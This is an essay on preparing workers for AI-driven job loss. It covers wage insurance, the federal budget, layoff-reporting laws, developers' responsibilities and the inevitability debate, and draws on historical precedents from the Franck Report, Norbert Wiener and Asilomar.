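Equitable Growth's *Five policy planks to prepare U.S. workers for dislocation* argues that uncertainty about the pace and scale of job losses does not excuse failing to help workers now. This argument is most convincing for measures that would be worth having whatever happens with AI, since workers will keep losing jobs to trade and older kinds of technology.

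Solon and Gramm, in *Government Won't Help AI Job Transition*, reply that past programmes did little for displaced workers and raised costs for everyone else. The evidence on training partly supports them. The studies that Dynan and colleagues review show mixed results, with few large and lasting gains in pay. But some programmes did well, especially those that screened applicants and trained them for local industries that were hiring. Wage insurance under Trade Adjustment Assistance substantially raised employment and earnings in the short run, but made no notable difference to long-run earnings. This record is a good argument against funding training indiscriminately, but a much weaker one against wage insurance.

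These plans mostly assume that displaced workers can find other jobs. In *Resilient by Design*, Marinescu (2025) recommends insurance and help with changing jobs if unemployment rises only briefly, but an income guarantee if mass joblessness persists. A legislature could write both into one law, with triggers that determine which applies. Anthropic also ties its proposals to the severity of unemployment.

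### Whether governments could pay

Dynan and colleagues estimated how AI would affect the federal budget over thirty years if Congress changed nothing. Without additional growth from AI, the Congressional Budget Office expects federal debt to rise from 101% of GDP to 175%.

| Scenario | Extra productivity growth per year | Fall in number of workers | Who gets the extra income | Debt after 30 years |
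|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone gains | 0.5 points | None | Everyone, in proportion | 136% of GDP |
| Inequality rises | 0.5 points | None | The top fifth | 126% |
| Jobs go and new ones appear | 0.5 points | 2% | The top fifth | 126% |
| Owners of capital gain | 1 point | 6% | Capital owners in the top fifth | 126% |

Debt ends up lower than expected in every scenario, even when millions of people lose their jobs. Dynan and colleagues assume that AI raises output enough to outweigh the lost wages, so this result does not refute Wenger's warning about the tax base. Their last scenario shows the weakness Wenger describes. In it, AI adds twice as much to productivity growth as in the other two scenarios where the gains go to the top fifth. Yet debt falls by the same 49 points, because the government collects only about $15 in tax from each extra $100 that goes to capital. If well-off workers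 and capital owners shared the gains, the government would collect about $26 from each extra $100, and debt would fall to 81% of GDP.

Much of the improvement might also disappear. In the first scenario, debt is 39 points lower than expected, and 30 of those points come from spending that grows more slowly than the economy. Retirees' pensions, for example, rise with prices rather than wages. If Congress let retirees and public services share in the growth, as it has tended to do, it would have far less left for displaced workers.

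A wage insurance scheme costing $15 billion a year would fit easily within any of these budgets, so a legislature can reasonably start one now. A basic income of $15,000 for everyone would cost more than $5 trillion a year, which is too much for any of these budgets and nearly as much as all federal spending apart from defence and interest. A legislature would need new taxes before it could promise one.

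Dynan and colleagues recommend considering small versions of several policies that Congress could expand later, such as a modern form of Trade Adjustment Assistance and modest public purchases of shares. This is close to Collingridge's advice to choose decisions that are easy to correct. Starting early also addresses his other worry, because people who grow rich from AI may become powerful enough to block such policies if Congress waits.

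### Laws on reporting AI layoffs

Legislators who want to target help or set policy triggers need to know which job losses AI has caused. In March 2025 New York's labour department, acting without a new law, added a question about automation to the form that employers file before mass layoffs. In Congress, the bipartisan AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act would require large companies and federal agencies to report AI-related layoffs to the Department of Labor. In late June 2026, Brookings listed that measure and similar ones in several states as bills that had not become law.

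Such a law would leave large gaps. Employers would have to judge the cause of layoffs themselves, and they have reasons to misreport it. A company that wants to impress investors may credit AI for layoffs it would have made anyway, while one that fears bad publicity may blame the economy. A translation agency that closes because its clients now use a chatbot could truthfully report that it never adopted AI. Layoff reports would also miss most of the jobs that young people never get because employers are hiring less.

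### What only developers can supply

Governments can run most of these plans without any special help from developers. The exceptions mainly concern early information.

| Part of the response | What it requires | Who has it |
|---|---|---|
| Unemployment and income triggers | National statistics | Government |
| Wage insurance | Each worker's old and new pay | Employers and tax authorities |
| Reports on layoffs and hiring | Staff records and managers' reasons | Deployers and other employers |
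| Preparing an industry before a release | Test results, launch dates and planned prices | Developers |
| Tracking which tasks people automate | Usage records across many customers | Developers |
| Steering research toward useful tools for workers | Control over research priorities | Developers, and public funders in part |
| Paying for benefits | Tax revenue | Government |
| A public stake in AI companies that are not yet listed | Shares | Developers and their investors |

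Usage records show what people ask a model to do, but not whether anyone lost a job as a result. They are much more useful when researchers can combine them with employers' payroll data. Neither developers nor employers can do this alone, so a statistics agency would have to arrange it.

Research priorities are harder for a government to change. At an event held by The Hamilton Project, an economic policy group at Brookings, the economist Daron Acemoglu said that government alone could not steer AI toward helping workers and that the industry's researchers also had to change their priorities. Tax rules and public purchasing can reward tools that make nurses or electricians more productive, but staff at AI companies still have to choose to build them.

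The need for money seldom means that only developers can act, because a legislature can tax them and everyone else who gains. Shares are a partial exception, because a fund that buys only listed shares could miss much of the early growth in AI companies' value. Private companies held 8% of American corporate capital in 2000 and 19% by 2025, according to figures that Dynan and colleagues cite. The legal scholars Jeremy Bearer-Friend and Sarah Polcz have proposed a one-time tax that generative AI companies would pay in shares. Developers could offer shares voluntarily before such a law exists. A legislature that made them pay would first have to define an AI company, and would then face the pacing problem in its most difficult form.

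## Whether technologists can control how AI spreads

People cannot have a duty to do what they have no power to do. Many AI developers say they have little power over how AI spreads, because rivals will build whatever they refuse to build and customers will decide which workers to dismiss. If that is true, it seems unfair to give developers any special responsibility for the result.

### The claim that full automation is inevitable

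Mechanize, a start-up that wants to automate the whole economy, has made a bold version of this argument. In the company's essay *The future of AI is already written*, Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) argue that physical constraints and economic incentives have largely fixed the course of technology. They compare humanity to a stream that reaches the valley floor whatever barriers people put in its way. They expect AI that fully replaces workers to win in the long run because it will be more useful than tools that assist people. In their view, technologists can choose only whether to hurry this along or wait for others to do it.

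Their main evidence is that different people often invent the same thing at about the same time. In 1886 Charles Martin Hall in the United States and Paul Héroult in France independently discovered the modern process for smelting aluminium. Hans von Ohain in Germany and Frank Whittle in Britain ran their first jet engines within about a month of each other in 1937. Lawyers for Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed papers for nearly identical telephones on the same day in 1876. Barnett and colleagues add that the Aztecs and the Spanish, after more than 10,000 years apart, both had irrigation, street grids, currency and professional armies.

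Barnett and colleagues also list failed attempts to hold technology back. Britain banned the export of industrial machinery in the early nineteenth century, but smugglers took the designs abroad. The American government tried to restrict strong encryption in the 1990s and gave up within five years. Barnett and colleagues don't count nuclear power, which many countries did restrict, as a counterexample, because coal and gas do nearly the same job. Nor do they count the worldwide halt to human cloning, since cloning would take decades to give anyone an advantage.

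In *Technocalvinism*, a reply from later the same month, Luke Drago accepts that inventions depend on earlier inventions but denies that this fixes their order or direction. The Aztecs put wheels on children's toys but never used them for transport. Renewable energy could not compete with fossil fuels until governments and investors spent heavily on it, and solar power then became cheaper as production grew. Drago also complains that no evidence could refute Mechanize's argument, because Mechanize can say a technology offered no decisive advantage whether people developed it early or chose not to develop it. Drago has a commercial interest too, since he co-founded Workshop Labs, which is developing AI models for individual users.

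Simultaneous invention is good evidence that a single inventor seldom matters much. If Bell had given up, people would still have had telephones. But Bell and Gray were both working toward something that telegraph companies and their customers would pay for, so their case does not show what inventors would have done if buyers, laws or public funders had rewarded something else. The history of solar power suggests that changing these rewards can matter a lot.

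Even a fixed sequence of inventions would not determine what happens to workers. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) argues that strong technological determinism, the view that technology follows its own internal logic and dictates social change, fails for much of human history because people and institutions influence how a society adopts a technology and what follows. For example, similar industrial robots were followed by lower employment in exposed American areas and higher employment in Japan. In *Jan Kulveit's Shortform*, Kulveit adds that Mechanize ignores the possibility that humanity will get better at acting together.

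Barnett and colleagues also concede that governments may be able to delay or regulate a technology's use. Delay matters a great deal for adaptation, even if society eventually adopts the same machines, because it leaves far fewer workers to dismiss. In the pricing model by Lehr and Restrepo, 4% of workers leave a threatened occupation each year, so about 8% would have left after two years and 56% after twenty.

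People who believe automation is inevitable should, if anything, see preparation as more urgent. Drago quotes an earlier article in which Barnett guessed there was a one-in-three chance that wages would fall below subsistence within 20 years. Mechanize answers that governments already redistribute income on a massive scale, so most people would share in the new wealth. If wages fell that far, people would depend on government payments to eat, and somebody would have to make sure the payments were large enough and hard for a later government to stop.

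### How people read the history of technology

More technical knowledge would not settle the dispute between Mechanize and Drago. Fisher and Severini argue in *Making AI Inevitable* (2025) that disagreements over whether AI will transform society come mostly from different views of history. They trace these disagreements to three questions: whether intelligence can exist outside biology, how far ahead anyone can usefully predict, and whether technological growth will accelerate, continue steadily or stall.

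Their best example is a long argument between the inventor Ray Kurzweil and the forecaster Theodore Modis, whose research supplied much of Kurzweil's data. Kurzweil thought the data showed exponential growth that would continue, while Modis thought they showed the middle of an S-curve, which rises steeply and then levels off. The two curves look alike until the S-curve starts to bend, so neither man could prove his case from the data. Modis also used an S-curve in 2005 to predict that internet use would settle at about 72%, but in the United States it has since passed 90%.

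AI has improved very quickly since Fisher and Severini wrote. This progress is evidence against sceptics who doubted what the technology could do, but it is weaker evidence about how employers and governments will respond.

Fisher and Severini also point out that believing a technology is inevitable can help make it so. A company that expects someone to build human-level AI soon has a strong reason to get there first, and its spending gives its rivals the same reason. A developer that tells recruits and investors that nobody can stop full automation is therefore influencing the outcome. Mechanize's essay ends by inviting software engineers to apply for jobs, which shows that the company thinks individual engineers can affect the timing. Drago thinks the invitation contradicts the essay's thesis, but it doesn't quite, because Mechanize says that people can hasten automation.

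### "Someone else will do it"

According to the replaceability argument, refusing to build a technology achieves nothing because someone else would build the same thing. This argument doesn't depend on a theory of history. The British philosopher Jonathan Glover examined it in his 1975 paper *It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It*. One of his examples is a scientist who takes a job developing chemical weapons. The scientist thinks the research should not happen, but knows that another scientist will do it if he refuses.

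Glover saw that people could excuse almost anything this way, since someone will always be willing to work as a hired killer. He also thought that anyone who judges actions by their consequences, as he was inclined to do, would find the argument hard to answer. He looked for an answer in the side effects of refusing. A scientist who turns down the job can instead do useful research that his replacement might never have done. His refusal may make weapons work slightly less respectable among his colleagues, and he can campaign against it without looking like a hypocrite. Glover admitted that these effects might not be enough if the scientist were obscure, had a family to feed and could find no other work.

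Glover used the term "spirals" for side effects that reinforce themselves. For example, when people sell a currency, confidence in it falls and more people sell. In AI, one company's release can lead its rivals to spend more and release sooner, so holding back might delay automation by more than the time those rivals appear to be behind. Holding back might also achieve nothing because, as Glover warned, people often cannot tell where a spiral starts or how fast it will grow.

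The argument also fails when people's contributions add up. Glover imagined 100 bandits who each steal one villager's lunch, a bowl of 100 beans. The next week they have moral doubts, so each bandit instead takes one bean from each of the 100 bowls. No villager could notice the loss of one bean, so each bandit believes he has harmed nobody, but all the villagers go hungry again. Glover concluded that each bandit is responsible for a hundredth of the harm. By the same reasoning, a developer cannot excuse itself by saying that its research brings automation forward by only a week. If 50 developers each do that, workers have nearly a year less to prepare.

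Some technologists are harder to replace than others. Drago cites reports that Meta offered one AI researcher $1 billion and, when he refused, another $500 million. No company would offer so much if it could easily hire someone equally good. Most engineers have far less power to slow their employer down by leaving.

But suppose the replaceability argument is sound. In January a developer has a model that could replace the 1,000 agents at the call-centre firm, and a rival will release an equally good model in July. As before, the agents lose $10 million in pay while they look for other work, or $7 million if they have six months' notice to prepare.

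| | Agents' loss without notice | Agents' loss with six months' notice |
|---|---|---|
| The developer releases in January | $10 million, starting in January | $7 million, starting in January |
| The developer abstains and the rival releases in July | $10 million, starting in July | $7 million, starting in July |

Abstaining gives the agents six more months in their jobs, which helps them, especially those close to retirement, but they still face the same loss afterwards. Preparation saves them $3 million whichever company releases the model. A developer that plans to release in January can warn labour officials the previous July, and one that abstains can tell them in January what its unreleased model can do and how soon it expects other developers to catch up.

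Planning is also harder to replace than building. A rival has a commercial reason to copy a profitable product, but little reason to publish the warning or usage data that another developer withholds. A developer's refusal to plan could therefore make a difference even if its refusal to build would change almost nothing. At most, the replaceability argument shows that developers have no duty to refrain from building, which doesn't rule out a duty to plan.

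The developer might reply that it has not made the agents worse off, since they would have lost their jobs by July anyway. That weakens the claim that it owes them something for contributing to their loss. But it still has duties based on benefit, foresight and capacity, whatever its rival would have done, because it collects the $8 million a year that the rival would have earned, it saw the change coming, and it has the test results that others need.

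Some engineers would refuse to build the model whatever the consequences. Glover discusses a principle he took from the Nobel lecture of the Russian novelist Aleksandr Solzhenitsyn, that a brave person will not help lies rule the world, even if they rule it anyway. Glover admired people who live like this, but he worried that they can care more about avoiding wrongdoing themselves than about what happens to everyone else. An engineer who quietly resigns in January has no part in the dismissals, but the agents still lose $10 million. They may lose less if she also tells a labour ministry as much about what the model can do as her legal duties of confidentiality allow.

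### What developers control

"Control" covers several decisions, and developers make only some of them.

| Decision | Who makes it | What the developer can do |
|---|---|---|
| When to release a model, and to whom | The developer | Give notice, or start with a few customers |
| Price | The developer, within limits set by competition | Charge more or less, or change what it charges for |
| Product design | The developer | Build software that answers calls alone, or software that helps an agent answer them |
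| What to do with usage data | The developer, for models it runs itself | Publish the data or share it with statistics agencies |
| Whether to dismiss staff | The deployer | Advise, or set conditions in the contract |
| When rival models come out | The rivals | Support rules that bind every company |
| How people use downloaded models | Whoever has a copy | Very little after release |

The last row has become more important. A model's weights are the numbers it learns during training, and anyone who has them can run the model on their own computers. Some developers let anyone download their models' weights. By late 2026 the best of these open-weight models came from Chinese companies and were some months behind the leading American models.

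American firms also use Chinese AI models. In October 2025 Airbnb's chief executive, Brian Chesky, said his company relied heavily on Alibaba's Qwen models, which he called good, fast and cheap.

Open-weight models limit what an American developer can achieve through its prices. In Lehr and Restrepo's example, a dominant company charges $13.20 an hour for AI that costs $10 an hour to run, which keeps wages a little higher for the workers who compete with it. A deployer that can download a model of similar quality pays only the cost of running it, so it has no reason to pay the extra $3.20. The company that published the weights can't raise the price either, and it can't withdraw the model if the effects are bad.

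When a firm runs a downloaded model on its own machines, the model's developer also cannot see what the firm uses it for. As more firms do this, the data that developers publish will cover a smaller share of AI use, and statistics agencies will need to ask firms directly how they use AI.

Yet the company that trains an open-weight model has complete control over it until it publishes the weights. Because it cannot undo the release, it has more reason than other developers to test the model and warn people beforehand.

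Governments can also influence how quickly such models improve. Since November 2026 the United States has required licences for advanced chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies. Training a leading model takes many such chips. If the rule slows a rival, a developer's restraint provides more time than it otherwise would. The US government has not used this power to protect call-centre agents, and it cannot recall models that people have already downloaded.

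### When steering beats sharing the gains afterwards

Developers also choose which kinds of AI to work on. They can steer toward AI that raises demand for human work, or they can build whatever produces the most, and governments can use taxes to share the proceeds. *Steering Technological Progress* (Korinek and Stiglitz, 2026) found that the benefits of steering are greater the less efficient a country's safety net is.

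Suppose a developer could build either of two tools for call centres. One replaces the agents, who lose $10 million while everyone else gains $20 million. The other helps the agents, who gain $1 million while everyone else gains $5 million. The replacement tool adds $10 million to total income, and the other tool adds only $6 million. If taxes could move money at no cost, the replacement tool would be better for everybody. The government could collect $11 million from everyone else and give it to the agents, leaving the agents $1 million ahead and everyone else $9 million ahead.

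Taxes have costs, because governments must administer them and people may work or invest less. If 30 cents of every tax dollar is lost this way, the government must collect $15.7 million to deliver $11 million. The winners then keep $4.3 million, less than the $5 million they would have gained from the assistant. In this example, steering is better whenever taxes waste more than about 27 cents per dollar.

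The 2025 version of *Steering Technological Progress* gives the general condition for the best choice of technology:

F_A = Σ c′(T_i) · F_ℓA · ℓ_i

Here A is a feature of the technology that people can choose, such as how far it assists workers instead of replacing them, and F_A is the change in total output when A rises slightly. F_ℓA · ℓ_i is the resulting change in person i's income from the labour or capital they supply. T_i is the tax that person pays, which is negative for people who receive benefits, and c′(T_i) is the extra cost of collecting one more dollar from them. Σ means the sum over everyone.

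If transfers cost nothing, c′ is zero for everyone and the condition becomes F_A = 0, so society should choose the technology that produces the most and redistribute the income afterwards. If transfers are costly, c′ is higher for people who pay tax than for people who receive help. A change in technology that moves income from owners to displaced workers then makes the right-hand side negative, so F_A must be negative too. This means society should accept some lost output, up to the amount that would be lost by moving the same income through the tax system.

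*The Economic Benefits and Costs of AI* (2026) assumes that people work just as much whatever their taxes are, so taxes cause no such waste in its model. In that case, transfers from workers whom AI makes more valuable to workers whom it replaces can leave both groups better off without anyone steering AI's development. But such transfers seldom cross borders, so they would probably not reach a dismissed agent in Manila, whom a different product might have kept in work.

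In *Designing Policy to Steer Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, Korinek gives two possible reasons for wanting well-paid jobs for everyone who can work. Jobs may give people meaning, or transfers may be too difficult politically. People who care about the meaning jobs provide would want some steering of AI progress even in a country with an excellent tax system.

Steering becomes less useful once human work has lost most of its value. A tool that makes a worker 10% more productive might add $2 an hour to her pay when she earns $20, but only 20 cents when she earns $2. Korinek and Stiglitz find that the benefits of steering rise at first as technology devalues labour, then fall beyond a threshold. They argue that past this point policy should rely more on redistribution, and they think steering should aim increasingly at human well-being instead of workers' productivity.

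### Choosing the right technology, and selling it

Steering AI requires knowing which kinds help workers, and many people doubt that anyone can tell in advance. The 2025 version of *Steering Technological Progress* shows how hard this is even in an economy with only two groups, workers and owners of capital. Suppose a new technology makes capital 10% more productive relative to labour. Capital's pay relative to labour's then changes by about (σ − 1)/σ × 10%, where σ measures how easily firms can substitute machines for people. If σ is 0.5, capital's relative pay falls by 10%, because firms need people to work with the better machines. If σ is 2, it rises by 5%. Whether the technology favours workers or owners therefore depends on σ, which nobody can measure for a kind of AI that does not exist yet.

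Drago, who favours steering, admits that people cannot know the details until they try to build the alternatives. A developer can still learn from small trials, however. It could give an assistant to ten call centres, compare their hiring and pay over a year with those of ten similar centres without it, and change the product if the agents are worse off. Some differences in developers' incentives are also visible at the start. A developer that charges for each call its software resolves without a person profits from replacing agents, whereas one that charges for each agent using the software loses revenue when agents are replaced.

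Competition is a harder problem. In the call-centre example, the software costs $8,000 a year for each agent it replaces, while an agent on $40,000 with a $2,000 assistant costs $42,000. To be worth the extra money, she would have to do more than five times as much work as the software, or handle calls that it can't. A developer that sold only the assistant would probably lose this customer to a rival. For the same reason, Anthropic wants any rules on the pace of displacement to apply to every firm.

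Drago hopes that workers will buy tools that keep them employable. Workers far outnumber employers, and he thinks that selling to so many customers would help developers improve the tools faster. But employers still decide whether to keep their workers, and Drago accepts that the market for these tools would become much less attractive if people lost their incomes. He therefore wants developers to start building them before automation has gone far.

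Governments can make the choice less expensive for developers. *From Firms to Computation* (2025) summarises Acemoglu's proposals, which include taxing labour and capital equally, so that firms gain no tax advantage by replacing people, and giving research subsidies and tax credits to AI that complements workers. Equal taxes alone would not save the call-centre jobs, because American employers pay only about $3,000 a year in payroll tax on a $40,000 salary, and the software costs $34,000 less than the agent. Equal taxes would matter more where workers and software cost nearly the same. Subsidies could help where a tool for workers is promising but not yet cheap enough to sell, as solar panels once were.

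## Atomic scientists, Norbert Wiener and the Asilomar geneticists as precedents

Scientists have sometimes tried to influence how others used their discoveries, even when they could not control it. The atomic scientists of 1945, Norbert Wiener and the geneticists who met at Asilomar in 1975 all accepted some responsibility for the consequences of their work, though only Wiener's campaign was about jobs. Their results ranged from almost nothing to an act of Congress.

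### The Franck Report

On June 2, 1945, the physicist Arthur Compton told staff at the Manhattan Project's Metallurgical Laboratory in Chicago the conclusions of the Interim Committee, which was advising on the atomic bomb. Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project* describes a flurry of activity among the staff. Nine days later, seven of them, led by the Nobel laureate James Franck, had finished a reply.

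In *The Franck Report*, Franck, Hughes and colleagues (1945) argued that other countries would soon be able to build atomic bombs. The United States would then be especially vulnerable because so much of its population and industry was in a few large cities. The scientists thought its best protection was an international agreement to control atomic energy, and that a surprise attack on Japan would make other governments less willing to trust it. They therefore recommended demonstrating the bomb in an uninhabited area first. They claimed no authority over national policy, but felt obliged to write because they knew of a grave danger that the public had not heard about.

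Because of wartime secrecy, their only channel was a memorandum to the Secretary of War, Henry Stimson. Franck took it to Washington on June 12, but an aide falsely told him that Stimson was away, according to the Nuclear Museum. Compton added a covering note criticising the report for overlooking the lives that a quick end to the war might save. Stimson may never have read the report.

The Interim Committee also had its own panel of four senior physicists: Compton, Ernest Lawrence, Robert Oppenheimer and Enrico Fermi. In *Science Panel's Report to the Interim Committee*, the panel wrote that it could propose no demonstration "likely to bring an end to the war" and that scientists had no special competence in the political, social and military problems that atomic power raised. On June 21 the committee concluded that the United States should use the bomb on Japan without warning. Neither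 the committee nor the panel seriously considered international control, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2005).

Franck's group started late, since the committee had already recommended on June 1 that the bomb be used. The group's members could not appeal to Congress or the public, and officials could point to more eminent physicists who disagreed with them. Better access might not have helped. *Candor and Integrity in Science* (Holton, 2005) describes how the Danish physicist Niels Bohr tried and failed to interest Roosevelt and Churchill in ways of averting a nuclear arms race.

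### The campaign for civilian control

After the bombing of Hiroshima and Nagasaki, the War Department asked the scientists to say as little as possible, and for about two months they complied. *The Natural Business of a Scientist* (Drueding, 2004) traces the end of their silence to October 3, 1945, when the department released the May–Johnson bill. The scientists thought the bill would give the military control of nuclear research and continue wartime secrecy in peacetime. By the end of the month, people from every major Manhattan Project laboratory had gathered in Washington to found the Federation of Atomic Scientists.

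Most of the campaigners were young. Only six of the 23 delegates at the federation's Washington office that November were 35 or older. All four physicists on the Interim Committee's panel stayed out of the movement, since they could already advise the government privately. The campaigners gave lectures and radio interviews, wrote for newspapers and lobbied members of Congress. By December they had essentially defeated the May–Johnson bill. They then supported a rival bill from Senator Brian McMahon, which became the Atomic Energy Act in August 1946 and put a civilian commission in charge.

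The victory was incomplete. As tension with the Soviet Union grew, Congress added stricter secrecy rules, and opponents portrayed scientists who objected as possible spies. The campaigners cared even more about international control, but had less idea how to achieve it. The United States proposed a plan they liked at the United Nations, but negotiations deadlocked. Winning over American voters did little to persuade Soviet leaders. From 1947 many politically active scientists had trouble getting security clearances, and by 1950 the movement was effectively over.

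The campaigners succeeded when they had a specific bill to oppose, a senator with an alternative and a legislature that could decide the matter alone. They also had a personal interest in the outcome, because military control would have restricted their own research. Unlike Franck's group, they could speak publicly. A developer that wants to warn of job losses can likewise publish its warning as well as send it to a labour ministry.

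### Wiener's refusal to share his research

During the Second World War, Wiener worked on automatic aiming for anti-aircraft guns. Afterwards, a researcher developing guided missiles at an aircraft company asked him for a copy of a wartime paper. Wiener refused in an open letter, *A Scientist Rebels* (Wiener, 1947), published in the *Atlantic Monthly*. He argued that the bombing of Hiroshima and Nagasaki had shown that providing scientific information was not necessarily innocent, so a scientist had to consider who would receive it. He said he would publish nothing further that might do damage in the hands of "irresponsible militarists."

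Wiener knew that his refusal would not stop the missile project. He told the researcher to ask the government organisation that the paper belonged to. He valued the refusal mainly as a chance to raise the moral issue and alert other scientists to it before they faced similar requests.

In *The Dilemma of a Scientist in the Age of Cybernetics*, a passage from his book *Cybernetics*, Wiener (1948) argued that scientists could not suppress the new automatic machines. If responsible people abandoned the field, they would leave it to "the most irresponsible and most venal of our engineers." He concluded from this replaceability argument that he should warn a large public about where the work was leading. He also thought scientists should keep their own research to fields far from war and exploitation, such as physiology.

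Since workers had the most to lose, Wiener began with the unions. He reached one or two senior people in the Congress of Industrial Organizations, a federation of American unions, who were sympathetic but could take the matter no further. Wiener blamed the way unions chose and trained their officials. Most had come straight from the shop floor and were experts in disputes over pay and conditions, but were not prepared for larger questions about the future of work. According to Adamson's *The socialism of Norbert Wiener*, he also warned a leader of the typographers' union that machines would take over the trade within a generation. The leader basically ignored the warning, which proved correct.

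### The letter to Walter Reuther

In August 1949 Wiener tried again with Walter Reuther, president of the United Auto Workers. A leading industrial corporation had recently asked Wiener whether it should start making automatic control devices. He knew what technical advice he would give, but he turned the company down because he did not want to be responsible for the resulting unemployment. He expected other people to give industry the same idea before long.

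In the letter, Wiener forecast factories without employees and asked Reuther to take the danger seriously enough to form a policy. He suggested two. The union could itself help produce the machines and secure the profits for an organisation "dedicated to the benefit of labor," or it could try to have the ideas suppressed altogether. Wiener promised to support either policy without payment. He also offered Reuther his technical and social ideas, along with chapters from his next book, *The Human Use of Human Beings*.

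If Reuther wasn't interested, Wiener expected to look for an industrial group with a liberal and honest labour policy and give it his ideas. He admitted he knew of no group that was both honest enough to trust and strong enough to keep control of the results.

Reuther telegraphed back that he was deeply interested and wanted to meet once the union had finished negotiating with Ford. The Reuther Library's *Norbert Wiener Papers* (2009) lists correspondence between the two men from 1949 to 1952, but no joint plan came of it.

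The union's more urgent business probably explains this better than Wiener's complaint about union officials, since he told Reuther that the new generation of leaders had largely outgrown their predecessors' narrow view. Union members wanted a pension agreement within weeks, while the crisis Wiener predicted was probably a decade or more away. His proposals were also hard for a union to carry out. Making control machinery would have taken engineers, factories and capital, and suppressing it would have required the cooperation of every rival manufacturer. Wiener did not suggest a law that Reuther could ask Congress to pass or a contract clause that he could propose to Ford.

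Wiener had little bargaining power. He was one professor with no essential patent, and by his own account the ideas were "very much in the air." He could offer advice, but he could not delay the machines or pay for anyone's retraining.

Wiener went on warning the public. In his 1956 autobiography, quoted in IEEE Technology and Society Magazine (2017), he described deciding to move from the greatest secrecy to "the greatest publicity." Time's *Come the Revolution* reports that he gave his usual warning at a dinner for business managers in Manhattan, and that many businessmen agreed that the revolution he had predicted was under way. Businessmen had more power than the unions to act on the warning but less reason to, since automation would save them money on wages. Wiener's *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960) is mostly about a different danger, that learning machines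 might act too fast for people to understand and correct them in time.

### Bridgman's objection

The physicist Percy Bridgman, who won the Nobel Prize in 1946, thought society had no right to make such demands on scientists. *Prof Bridgman Asks Agreement on Bomb* (1945) reports that he told a Harvard audience that responsibility for the bomb lay with the government and people who had called for it. He developed the argument in a 1947 essay, *Scientists and Social Responsibility*.

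Bridgman took "responsibility" to mean a moral obligation to ensure that society uses scientific discoveries well. If scientists have that duty, society has a right to demand that they perform it and to punish them if they don't. He denied that a free society could have such a right. He thought it amounted to taking people's labour simply because they had the ability, and he compared it to the Marxist slogan "from each according to his ability." He also thought the duty would leave no time for science, since a researcher would have to keep forecasting the uses of each discovery and lobbying for laws to control them. Society already had politicians who could regulate industries and decide which research to fund.

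Bridgman's conduct was more complicated. In 1939, Holton recounts, he closed his laboratory to visiting scientists from totalitarian states because their governments might exploit what they learned. *Bridgman and the Normative Independence of Science* (Jalloh, 2024) shows that he volunteered for war work and measured how uranium and plutonium behave under extreme pressure, which helped in designing the type of bomb dropped on Nagasaki. In 1955 he signed the Russell–Einstein manifesto, an appeal for peace in response to the hydrogen bomb.

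That decision closely resembled Wiener's in 1947. Both men chose whom to help based on what the recipients might do. Wiener defended his independence in Bridgman's terms, writing that he would not accept "a censorship in which I do not participate." They disagreed about whether scientists have a duty to make such choices. Bridgman would accept responsibility voluntarily, but he thought nobody else could require it of him.

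In *The Moral Responsibilities of Scientists*, the philosopher Heather Douglas (2003) rejects this exemption. She starts from everyone's duty to avoid recklessness and negligence. Someone who burns the brush off their field in a dry summer is negligent if they don't think about how to control the fire, and reckless if they know it may spread and light it anyway. In both cases they are responsible for their neighbour's losses, although they never intended them. Some professions do release people from ordinary duties. A defence lawyer, for example, need not report a client's past crimes, but only because other people in the legal system have the job of uncovering them.

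Douglas sees no comparable system in science. Scientists make many decisions with social consequences during research, where outsiders cannot see them. If scientists refuse to consider those consequences, somebody else will have to supervise the decisions, and scientists will lose the freedom Bridgman wanted to protect. Knowledge also doesn't outweigh everything else, since nobody would hand over their children for chemical testing even if it were the best way to learn what a substance does.

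Jalloh defends a more limited version of Bridgman's view, arguing that a scientist acting as a scientist should aim only at understanding, but can have other commitments as a teacher or a citizen. In Jalloh's analogy, a chess player acting purely as a chess player should make the move most likely to win, even if a worse move would teach the opponent more.

Bridgman was right that nobody can guarantee a discovery will be used well, and his argument counts against holding an engineer responsible for every later use of a model. It is much weaker against a duty to report known effects, because reporting takes far less time than answering for every use and doesn't forbid any research. Bridgman's argument also protects the search for knowledge, but a developer that licenses software to call centres is running a business. Society routinely places conditions on businesses that it would not place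 on someone thinking about physics.

Douglas's fire is an imperfect comparison for displacement, because a fire that spreads benefits nobody, while automation can make many people better off. A developer that releases a model knowing it will displace workers is reckless only if the risk to them is unreasonable, which depends on how large the benefits are and whether they will have help.

Oppenheimer's position was less consistent. In his lecture *Physics in the Contemporary World* (1948), he wrote that "the physicists have known sin," but he also called scientists' responsibility for the fruits of their work very modest and necessarily ineffective. He feared this responsibility could become an excuse for meddling in subjects they did not understand. His pessimism about effectiveness is hard to reconcile with the Atomic Energy Act, which younger physicists had helped win the year before he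 spoke. His warning about competence is more persuasive, and it applies to AI researchers who design welfare policy without economists or benefit officials.

### Asilomar

In the early 1970s biologists learned to cut DNA from one organism and join it to DNA from another, producing recombinant DNA. Paul Berg of Stanford University planned to put genes from a monkey virus into a bacterium related to ones that live in the human gut. The virus causes tumours in rodents. Colleagues worried that the altered bacteria might escape and infect people, and Berg postponed the experiment.

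In July 1974 Berg and ten other scientists published a letter asking researchers everywhere to hold off on certain experiments, including those that would give bacteria new toxins, new antibiotic resistance or genes from animal viruses. They also asked the National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funded much of American biomedical research, to consider writing guidelines. As far as anyone knows, researchers respected the pause.

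About 140 people, most of them biologists, met at the Asilomar conference centre in California in February 1975 to decide what should replace the voluntary moratorium on some recombinant DNA experiments. They agreed that most of the work could resume under precautions that matched the estimated risk. Riskier experiments would need more secure laboratories and weakened bacteria that could not survive outside the laboratory, and scientists should not yet attempt the most dangerous experiments. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) issued detailed rules based on this approach in June 1976. Institutions that broke the rules could lose their NIH funding, but compliance was voluntary for private companies.

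No known epidemic resulted from the research, and the NIH began relaxing the rules within a few years as evidence accumulated that the risks were lower than scientists had feared. By 1982 patients could buy human insulin made by altered bacteria. The experiments may have been safe all along, so this does not prove that the rules prevented a disaster. But the pause gave scientists time to assess the risks, and it delayed a limited set of experiments by only about seven months.

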